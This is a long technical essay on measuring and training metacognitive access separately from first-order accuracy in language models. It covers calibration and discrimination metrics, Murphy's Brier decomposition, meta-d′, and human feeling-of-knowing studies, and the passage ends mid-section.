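# Metacognitive access and first-order accuracy as separate targets in model training

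## What it means to know whether one is right

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. Examples include planning how to study for an exam and noticing that one no longer follows an argument. It also includes the ability to tell whether one's answer to a question is right, which is different from the ability to produce right answers.

Suppose someone meets a former colleague and cannot recall her surname, but feels sure they would recognise it. A friend reads out ten surnames, and the right one is immediately obvious. The person's judgment about their memory was correct even though they could not recall the name. Psychologists call such a judgment a feeling of knowing, and they have built an experimental method around it. The opposite also happens when people immediately give a name with complete confidence and are wrong.

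First-order accuracy is how often a person's or machine's answers are right. Metacognitive access is the ability of a person or machine to use information about its own state to tell whether its answer is, or will be, right. The narrower term is useful because "metacognition" has come to be used loosely in artificial intelligence. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), found no agreed definition and many papers that use the word for little more than a model revising its own output.

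Steyvers and Peters (2025) argue in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that people who take advice from language models need to know when it is dependable. A model that is right nine times in ten is much more useful if something flags the wrong answers. It is less clear whether developers can train this flagging without also training the answers, and whether training either one makes the other worse.

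### Scoring confidence against the facts

Researchers have to infer metacognitive access by comparing a system's confidence with whether its answers are right. Confidence here means any number or statement taken as the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The comparison can measure calibration or discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

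An invented example shows how far accuracy can diverge from knowing whether one is right. Respondents A, B and C answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 45 of the 50 easier questions right and 15 of the 50 harder ones, for a total of 60. A reports 60% confidence in every answer. B reports 90% on the easier half and 30% on the harder half, and C reports 99% and 80%.

| Respondent | Confidence, easier half | Confidence, harder half | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
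|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| C | 99% | 80% | 0.295 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − mean confidence in group b|

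Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, and a lower error is better. A has a single group, with confidence and accuracy both at 0.60, so its error is zero. B's error is also zero, because confidence equals accuracy in each of its two groups. C's confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.09 on the easier half and by 0.50 on the harder half, for an average error of 0.295.

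AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet. Someone draws one right and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of bets won, with a tie counting as half a win, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. With B, the right answer comes from the 90% group and the wrong one from the 30% group in 45/60 × 35/40 of draws, or about 0.66. The two answers have equal confidence in another 0.31 of draws, and adding half of those gives an AUROC of 0.81. C has the same AUROC because it puts the answers in the same order as B, and AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. A gives every answer the same confidence, so every bet is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5.

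The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − y)²

A lower score is again better, and both kinds of failure raise it. B scores best. C scores worse than A, even though you can tell from C's numbers, but not from A's, which half an answer came from, because C is heavily penalized for assigning 80% to answers that are mostly wrong.

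C's fault is easier to correct than A's. Anyone who has seen C's record can read "99%" as 90% and "80%" as 30%, which makes C equivalent to B as long as new questions resemble the old ones. No such correction would help A, because there is no difference in A's numbers to use. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a respondent says 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. The respondent's discrimination is perfect, but a listener who took the numbers at face value would be badly misled.

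First-order accuracy also affects these scores. Suppose respondent D gets 90 of the 100 questions right and says 90% every time. D's ECE is zero and the Brier score is 0.09, the best so far, although D cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of evaluating models by ECE and Brier score because these scores combine how much a model knows with how well its confidence tracks that knowledge. Accuracy affects AUROC too. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) point out that the same person will appear to discriminate better on an easy task than on a hard one, and they recommend meta-d′, which expresses discrimination in the units of task performance.

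All of this requires a confidence value for each answer. A person who estimates afterwards that they got 75% of a set of face–name pairs right, and is correct, is calibrated as *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* defines the term. But the estimate doesn't show whether they could have said which pairs they missed.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A person can simply give a confidence rating. With a language model there are several places to look, and they do not agree.

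The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Each answer therefore comes with probabilities attached, which is what matters most here. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describes the process in detail.

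One source of confidence is the probability a model assigns to each token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability the model gave to "B". For a longer answer, they usually take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that length alone does not lower the score. They can also show the model its finished answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "true". A second source is stated confidence, where the prompt asks for a percentage and the model generates one as text, as it does any other output. The third is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict correctness from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to the next token. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged.

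*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested how much this choice affects the result, using five open models and four question sets. It kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and varied only the text that preceded the answer when its token probability was measured. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question, barely above guessing, and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. A researcher could therefore have concluded that either source was better, depending on the preceding text, which some papers do not report.

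The level of confidence varies as widely as the ranking. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence computed from token probabilities for the same answers. A gap of at least 60 points is possible only where accuracy is 40% or less, so the finding describes models that get most answers wrong, which is when users most need a warning.

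### Holding information and reporting it

These disagreements raise the possibility that a system contains information about its own correctness but fails to report it, as people sometimes do. Fleming and Lau mention a subject who rates every trial "low confidence" out of shyness, despite an intact ability to judge. These ratings look like A's, but they would be poor evidence of how well the subject could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

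*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) provides a clear machine example. It tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, on pictures degraded in various ways. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including a low-light condition in which accuracy fell to 0.22. Internal confidence from the same predictions separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.99. Each condition had only about 100 cases, so the individual figures are rough, but the contrast between stated and internal confidence is too large to be sampling error.

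Reports can also fail more mildly. Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events, and compared its stated probabilities with a probe on its activations. The two discriminated equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756, but the stated probabilities were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.093 compared with the probe's 0.044. Forecasts given a stated probability of 0.75 came true only 44% of the time. As with C, the stated probabilities preserved the ranking and only their scale was off.

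Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, attribute such failures to readout. In three families of open models, they found one direction in the activations that tracked how often the model got a question right and another that tracked its stated confidence. The two were almost perpendicular, so movement along one revealed almost nothing about the other. When they read the accuracy signal with a probe and shifted the stated confidence to match it, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven.

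The probe's success is good evidence that the information is present. It does not settle whether the model has metacognitive access, because the researchers supplied the link between the signal and the report by fitting the probe to labels showing which answers were right. A botanist can identify past droughts from a tree's rings, but this does not show that the tree can tell a wet year from a dry one. Access in the sense defined above requires the system itself to use the information.

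An animal or a machine can use its confidence without putting it into words. Steyvers and Peters cite experiments in which rats waited longer for a reward after decisions they were more confident about, so waiting time served as a confidence rating. Servajean and Servajean note that an AI system acting alone, such as a fully autonomous car, has to assess its own reliability but has no one to report it to. An adviser has to assess its reliability and also report it to the person it advises.

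A model's reported confidence may track something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. On that reading, a stated 90% is closer to a readiness to commit to the answer than to an estimate of the odds that it is right. Liu and colleagues observe that even a perfectly faithful report may be miscalibrated, because the internal uncertainty it conveys may not match the model's accuracy.

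### How training changes a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The later experiments all take place after that stage, and most use one of two methods.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Each example pairs an input with the desired output, and fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that output more probable. To teach a model to state its confidence, one can pair each question with the percentage it should state, such as the share of its earlier attempts at that question that were right.

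In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts without a reference answer, a scoring procedure rewards each attempt, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more probable. In correctness-only reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final answer, which a program checks by verifying the result of a mathematics problem or running the code. GRPO, a common algorithm described by van Duijn and colleagues, samples several answers to the same question and scores each relative to the rest. A correctness-only reward doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded answer, or a hesitant mistake from a confident one. A designer who wants the reward to reflect these differences can include the model's stated confidence, for example by using the Brier score.

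Both methods usually change weights that affect the model's answers as well as its confidence, so in principle we should expect side effects. A probe cannot have side effects because it is outside the model.

### Three questions that are often run together

The example of A and B shows that two systems can have equal accuracy and very unequal discrimination. How much real systems differ has to be measured. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* compared four models over 224,000 trials and found that the information in their confidence varied by a factor of about two, and that ranking the models by accuracy did not predict their ranking on this measure. Four models are few for a general claim about how the two rankings relate, but they are enough to show that the more accurate model need not have the more informative confidence.

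It takes a training study to find out whether metacognitive access and first-order accuracy can be trained separately, because differences between systems don't show whether training can improve one and leave the other unchanged. It can also be hard to tell what the training taught. Yax and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked accuracy. In other domains it tracked output consistency, which is how concentrated a model's probability was on one answer, right or wrong. In those domains, a model that consistently gave the same wrong answer would report high confidence in it.

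Even if accuracy and metacognitive access can be improved separately, improving one may harm the other, and the measure affects whether it seems to do so. Suppose A studies until 80 of the 100 answers are right but still says 60% for each. A's ECE rises from 0 to 0.20, although A is no worse than before at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a trainer persuades B to say 60% for every answer, B loses all ability to signal which answers are wrong, but B's ECE stays at exactly zero.

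## How far confidence and accuracy can vary apart in theory

When the trainer trained B to say 60% for every answer, B's ECE stayed at zero, but its Brier score worsened from 0.15 to 0.24. This is because the Brier score depends on discrimination as well as calibration. In 1973, Allan Murphy, who studied weather forecasts, showed how to separate the two. His formula can be used to work out which changes in confidence leave the answers unchanged.

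### Murphy's decomposition

Put all the answers that share a confidence value P_k into group k. Let n_k be the number of answers in the group, a_k the share of them that are right, and ā the accuracy over all N answers. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the result in this form:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration term = Σ (n_k / N) × (P_k − a_k)²
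- resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (a_k − ā)²
- uncertainty = ā × (1 − ā)

Within one group, the mean squared error is (P_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k). The first term is miscalibration. The second is the variance of right and wrong answers inside the group, which no single confidence value could remove. Averaged over the groups, this variance equals the overall variance, ā(1 − ā), minus the variance between groups, which is the resolution.

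| Respondent | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.129 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.279 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Siegert shows that each term is also a difference between two Brier scores. Replacing C's confidence values with the accuracy of each group turns C into B and lowers the score by 0.129, which is C's calibration term. B's score is 0.09 lower than that of A, which reports the overall accuracy every time, and this difference is B's resolution. D has the lowest score only because uncertainty is small at 90% accuracy. Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, so distinguishing right answers from wrong ones could lower D's score by at most 0.09, compared with 0.24 for A.

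The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that such rules assess calibration and resolution together, so researchers who use one as a training reward are rewarding both.

Resolution is close to discrimination, but it differs from AUROC because it squares the differences between groups and so ignores their direction. If B said 30% on the easier half and 90% on the harder half, resolution would still be 0.09, but AUROC would fall from 0.81 to 0.19 and the Brier score would rise to 0.51. Anyone who noticed the reversal could recover all the information.

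The formula is exact only if each group contains a single confidence value. Token probabilities rarely repeat, so researchers usually sort them into bins, and the three terms then no longer sum to the Brier score. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe found that for one set of sea-temperature forecasts, the sum exceeded the Brier score by up to 25% with only a few bins.

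### Relabelling confidence

The correction that turns C into B comes after the answers, so it can't change them, and it leaves AUROC at 0.81. The same is true of any relabelling that keeps the confidences in the same order.

Anyone with a set of marked answers can easily change calibration alone by relabelling confidence levels. Relabelling can merge groups of answers, but it can't split a group into answers that are more likely and less likely to be right. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes resolution as the part of the uncertainty that the forecasts explain. Better discrimination means explaining more of that uncertainty, which takes more information. That information might come from the question itself or from the activations that a probe reads.

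Temperature scaling is a common way to relabel a neural network's confidence. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) traces it to work by Guo and colleagues in 2017. A network gives each option a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number T, which the researcher fits on questions with known answers. If one of two options has a logit 2 higher than the other's, its probability is 88%. With T = 2, the gap shrinks to 1 and the probability to 73%, but the same option still has the higher score, so the answer doesn't change. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which rescales the confidence of reasoning models in this way, notes that with two options the ranking of answers by confidence doesn't change either.

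With three or more options, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example in which the order of two answers reverses, from 57.6% and 51.2% confidence at the start to 41.1% and 42.8% at T = 3. This happens, for instance, when the first answer has two equally likely alternatives and the second has one strong alternative and one very weak one, because a high temperature raises weak alternatives most. According to the paper, the effect is possible in principle but negligible in practice.

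Other recalibration methods can worsen discrimination. Histogram binning replaces each confidence value with the accuracy of its bin, which leaves perhaps ten different values. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), it improved calibration but lowered AUROC, because answers that had differed in confidence were now tied.

Developers also apply a temperature while a model generates text, not just after it has answered. A higher value here makes unlikely tokens more frequent, which changes the answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* varied this setting for four open models. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose, but for three of the models, confidence remained about as informative about correctness. The fourth model's confidence became clearly more informative as its accuracy fell. Accuracy can therefore change a good deal while discrimination barely changes, at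 least under this rather crude intervention.

### Turning error detection into accuracy

Confidence and accuracy can't be entirely independent on questions with two options. Suppose B's questions are all true-or-false. On the harder half, B has 30% confidence in each answer, and 15 of the 50 are right. But anyone who gives "true" a 30% chance of being right gives "false" a 70% chance, and so should answer "false". If B switches all 50 answers, 35 of them become right and overall accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Someone who could detect every error could switch every wrong answer and get 100%.

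Switching also reduces discrimination. B now has 90% confidence in one half and 70% in the other, and AUROC drops from 0.81 to 0.66. The Brier score remains exactly 0.15, because 30% confidence in a wrong answer receives the same penalty as 70% confidence in a right one. B has the same information as before, but it now uses some of its information about errors to choose answers. A fall in AUROC after training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost information about its own correctness.

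Real models miss a little of this gain. Servajean and Servajean asked models to judge whether sentences were positive or negative and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. When Mistral-Medium-2508 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp gave the lowest rating, they were right less than half the time, so switching to the opposite answer would have made them more accurate. But they gave that rating on only 1.91% and 0.76% of trials, respectively, so switching could have raised either model's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

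Confidence and accuracy are less closely linked when a question has more options, because knowing that one answer is wrong helps less in finding the right one. Someone who correctly rules out one of four options and guesses blindly among the other three will be right a third of the time. If the question is who painted a picture, ruling out Vermeer leaves every other painter. A person could get 5% of such questions right and still know exactly which of their answers were correct.

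Even then, confidence can buy accuracy if there is time for several attempts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and let W be the chance that a right attempt has higher confidence than a wrong attempt at the same question, with ties counting half. Someone who makes two independent attempts and keeps the more confident one is right with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p) × W

With p = 0.6 and W = 0.5, this is 0.6, the same as p, so nothing is gained. With W = 0.81, it is 0.75. A model that detects its errors perfectly and makes five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of being right, can identify a right answer in 83% of cases. Attempts by the same model are usually not independent, and a model that never finds the answer gains nothing, however well it detects errors.

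W also differs from the AUROC that most papers report, which compares answers to different questions. B's confidence depends only on which half a question comes from, so two attempts at the same question would get equal confidence. That confidence would not help choose between them, even though B's AUROC is 0.81.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) uses models' assessments of themselves to direct extra computation while answering. It first checks whether the assessments are good enough to use. The thresholds include an AUROC of at least 0.60 and an ECE of at most 0.15. It rules the signal out if discrimination is at chance, which fits the arithmetic above because using the signal to choose between attempts then gains nothing, and no relabelling can help.

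Withholding less confident answers can also raise accuracy on those that remain. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Gemma remained more accurate but gained 17 points, compared with Llama's 26, because its confidence was less informative. Across the four models, the gain exactly followed how informative the model's confidence was and did not follow its accuracy.

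### Signal detection theory

For tasks with two options, psychologists use a well-developed theory, signal detection theory, to assess how good someone's discrimination is given how well they do the task. In one task from Servajean and Servajean, an observer decides whether a sentence comes from speech or from writing. In this theory, each sentence produces some amount of evidence, x, on a single scale. The values of x for spoken sentences follow a normal curve, and those for written sentences follow another with the same spread but a higher mean. The observer answers "written" whenever x exceeds a cutoff.

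The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the observer can do the task, wherever the cutoff lies. Researchers estimate it as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of written sentences that the observer calls written, and the false-alarm rate is the share of spoken sentences that the observer calls written. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

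Confidence comes from the same evidence as the answer. An error is unlikely when x is far from the cutoff, but near the cutoff the answer is barely better than chance. For an ideal observer with equally common options and the cutoff halfway between the means, the probability of being right is 1 / (1 + e^(−d′ × distance from the cutoff)). This probability never falls below one half, because an ideal observer would choose the other option if it were more likely to be right.

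The type-2 curve shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. "Type 1" refers to the task, and "type 2" to the judgment about one's own answer. For each confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under this curve is the AUROC.

Under this theory, AUROC rises with performance because most right answers move away from the cutoff as d′ grows, while errors still cluster near it. When d′ is small, the two normal curves overlap heavily, and right and wrong answers both tend to lie near the cutoff. For an ideal observer with d′ of 1, 2 and 3, accuracy is 69%, 84% and 93%, and AUROC is 0.66, 0.80 and 0.90. The observer uses the evidence perfectly in all three cases, so an AUROC of 0.66 could be the best possible result on a hard task but a poor one on an easy task.

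Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a person gave to their right and wrong answers. Because meta-d′ has the same units as d′, researchers can divide it by d′ to get metacognitive efficiency. Someone with d′ = 2 whose ratings look like those of an ideal observer with d′ = 1.5 has an efficiency of 0.75.

In the usual interpretation, described by Liu and colleagues, a ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answer, and a ratio below 1 means that some of that information is lost. A ratio above 1 means that confidence reflects information the answer did not, as when a person notices a slip just after pressing the button.

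### Whether any measure is free of task performance

Psychologists adopted the ratio largely because they believed it did not depend on task difficulty. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested this for 17 measures, using existing data from people who made simple visual judgments and rated their confidence.

Rahnev first checked that the measures respond to a real loss of discrimination. In a few percent of trials, he lowered confidence by one point if the answer was right and raised it by one point if it was wrong. All 17 measures fell. Average meta-d′, for example, fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of trials and to 0.72 when he altered 6%.

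He then compared easy and difficult conditions in three datasets, with 20, 466 and 484 participants. A measure independent of task performance would have stayed the same, but none of the 17 he tested did. AUROC was 2.29 standard deviations higher in the easiest condition than in the hardest, and meta-d′ was 2.47 higher, both very large effects. The ratio meta-d′/d′ changed far less but overcorrected slightly, falling by 0.18 standard deviations as the task became easier. The difference meta-d′ − d′ overcorrected more, falling by 0.58. Meta-uncertainty had the smallest effect, 0.06, but it was also by far the noisiest measure, and noise can hide a dependence on performance.

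The ratio also rises somewhat when people simply use higher ratings, and it becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, because it divides by d′. Its values for the same person on different days agreed poorly, with a reliability of 0.42 even with 400 trials per day. Rahnev still recommends it as the default because no other measure clearly beat it, and advises researchers to report several measures together.

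He also warns against the usual reading of a ratio above or below 1. Noise in where a person places the boundaries between ratings can lower the ratio without any loss of evidence, and mixing easy and hard questions can raise it. B is an extreme case of such mixing. Its AUROC is 0.81 over all 100 questions but exactly 0.5 within each half, because its confidence only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. Mixing matters more for training studies than the small remaining dependence on d′, since question sets for language models nearly always vary in difficulty.

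### Applying these measures to language models

Servajean and Servajean used the ratio in the setting psychologists designed it for. They gave three models three two-option tasks, with 10,000 or 20,000 trials for each pairing of model and task. The models had to judge sentiment, tell speech from writing, and detect whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence.

| Model | Task | d′ | meta-d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
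|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Sentiment | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
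| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

DeepSeek's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.57 between the first task and the third, but its ratio barely changes. The model performs much worse on the third task, so its confidence ratings have less information to draw on, and the lower AUROC does not indicate a collapse in self-knowledge. The two measures can also rank models differently. DeepSeek on the sentiment task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

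All nine ratios are below 1. This is usually interpreted to mean that the models did not use between a tenth and a third of the available evidence, though Rahnev's warning applies here too. The lowest AUROCs are also partly due to coarse ratings. On the missing-word task, Mistral used essentially two of the five points on the scale, which produced many ties, and ties pull AUROC towards 0.5.

Most tests of language models use open questions, for which the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ cannot be computed in the usual way. Computing d′ requires a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which come from choices between two options, and a model asked to name a river has no such choice. Some researchers therefore treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* objects that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forces their ratio close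 to 1. In its own data, ratios computed this way mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones.

Its alternative is an information measure:

normalised information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, and I(correct; confidence) is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The result is 0 for A and 0.30 for both B and C, because relabelling does not affect it. The four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30. The measure works for any kind of question, but unlike the ratio, it compares confidence with everything there is to know about correctness rather than with the evidence the model had when it answered. In this study it ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

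Marking errors can easily create a false link between accuracy and self-knowledge, as they did in earlier versions of the paper. Those versions reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence, with the two rankings exactly reversed. The author then checked the automatic marking against human judgments and found that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. With corrected marks, the rank correlation weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one question set and vanished on the other, and the author withdrew the claim. When a right answer is marked wrong, a model that was properly confident in it looks overconfident. Training that changes the length of a model's answers could produce the same false impression.

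A single figure can also hide large differences between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured AUROC for 33 models on a broad multiple-choice exam. One model had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but its AUROC was 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* also found that confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models.

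### The choice of confidence scale

Stated confidence depends on the scale as well as on the model. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for confidence on the usual scale from 0 to 100 and found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and answered only 79% of those correctly. Such clustering leaves most answers tied in confidence and makes expected calibration error (ECE) depend on how researchers choose the bins. For LLaMA-4-Maverick on one exam, the same answers and confidence values gave an ECE of 0.115 with bins of equal width and 0.078 with bins holding equal numbers of answers.

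They then changed only the confidence scale in the prompt. Accuracy stayed stable while discrimination changed. All six models, and a seventh added as a check, discriminated best on a scale from 0 to 20, where GPT-5.2's meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92 and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 1.65 to 1.73. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence at all, the models still gave numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell to 1.38.

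Dai and Wang also report efficiency ratios, but these are not comparable with those of Servajean and Servajean because Dai and Wang compute d′ from confidence, a method that *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* rejects. The changes in meta-d′ are easier to trust because each model answered the same questions with about the same accuracy on every scale. Rewording one line of a prompt can therefore improve or worsen measured discrimination without any training, so comparing a model before and after training is only safe if both tests use the same scale.

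## Feeling-of-knowing experiments and brain injury

The scores described so far measure how well confidence matches the facts, but not where the confidence comes from. Psychologists have studied the source of confidence since the 1960s, mostly in people who are trying and failing to remember something. The source matters for training because if confidence draws on the same process as the answers, it will be hard to improve one without affecting the other.

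### Recall, judge, recognise

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the method that much of this research still uses. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. When they could not recall an answer, they judged whether they still knew it. They then took a multiple-choice test, where the options for this question were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, people predicted fairly well which of the missing answers they would recognise.

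People make feeling-of-knowing judgments only about questions whose answers they have failed to recall, so they cannot score well simply by having the answer in mind. Researchers can check the judgments against measures other than recognition. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found that the judgments also predicted how well people relearned the answers. People with a stronger feeling of knowing also searched longer before giving up, but only on questions for which they had not guessed a wrong answer.

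Later studies usually score the judgments with a measure called gamma:

gamma = (agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements)

To compute gamma, one pairs each question whose answer the person recognised with each question whose answer they missed. A pair is an agreement if the person had a stronger feeling of knowing about the recognised answer, and ties are excluded. AUROC is based on the same comparison, but gamma is scaled to run from −1 to 1. A gamma of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and a gamma of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs that are not ties are agreements.

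### Direct access, familiarity and accessibility

Hart explained his result by direct access, supposing that memory contains a monitor that detects whether an item is stored, even when the person cannot retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this to a computer's file directory, which shows whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned. It would also make metacognitive access largely independent of first-order accuracy, because it would still work when retrieval failed.

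The cue-familiarity account holds that people assume they know an answer when the words of the question seem familiar, without judging the missing answer itself. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) gave people arithmetic problems and less than a second to decide whether to retrieve the answer or calculate it. Once participants had seen a pair of numbers many times, they tended to choose retrieval even if the experimenters had changed the operator, which made the problem new and meant they had no answer to it in memory.

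Koriat proposed a third account, accessibility, in which people begin to search their memory and judge by what comes to mind, such as a first letter, a similar-sounding name or the occasion on which they heard the answer. The feeling of knowing is stronger when more material comes to mind and when it comes more easily, whether or not it is correct.

All three accounts predict Hart's result, because people usually find a question familiar if they once learned the answer, and a stored answer usually brings related material to mind. To tell the accounts apart, experimenters had to vary one of these factors and hold the others constant.

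### Moving judgment and memory separately

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, used word pairs to vary cue familiarity and memory for the target. The first word of each pair later served as the cue for recalling the second, the target. To strengthen some targets, they had participants generate them instead of reading them, which is known to improve memory. To make some cues more familiar, they had participants rate how pleasant those words were in a separate task.

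Generating the targets improved recall but did not change feeling-of-knowing judgments about the words that participants failed to recall. Rating the cues raised the judgments but did not improve recall. In a later experiment with general-knowledge questions, priming either the cue or the target raised the judgments. After the experimenters corrected problems in that design, only priming the cue raised them.

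The result for cues is hard to reconcile with a monitor that simply detects the target, because the judgments rose while memory for the target stayed the same. The result for targets is weaker evidence against such a monitor, because participants judged only the words they had failed to recall. A treatment that improves recall removes the best-remembered words from that set. The remaining words may have been no stronger than those in the other condition, and then even a perfect monitor would have shown no difference.

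Confidence and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, traces the first such case to an experiment Tulving published in 1981. Participants studied a series of pictures and then picked the one they had seen from a pair. The wrong picture resembled either the right one or a different picture from the series. Participants were more accurate but less confident when it resembled the right one.

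### Counting what comes to mind

Koriat objected that experimenters in the research that followed Hart asked for a feeling-of-knowing judgment only when a participant did not answer correctly. For example, if the question was to name the principality between France and Spain, a participant who said "Andorra" would go on to the next question, but one who said "Liechtenstein" would be asked for a judgment, which revealed that the answer was wrong. This procedure treats every wrong answer as a failure to retrieve, although it may feel the same to the participant as a correct one.

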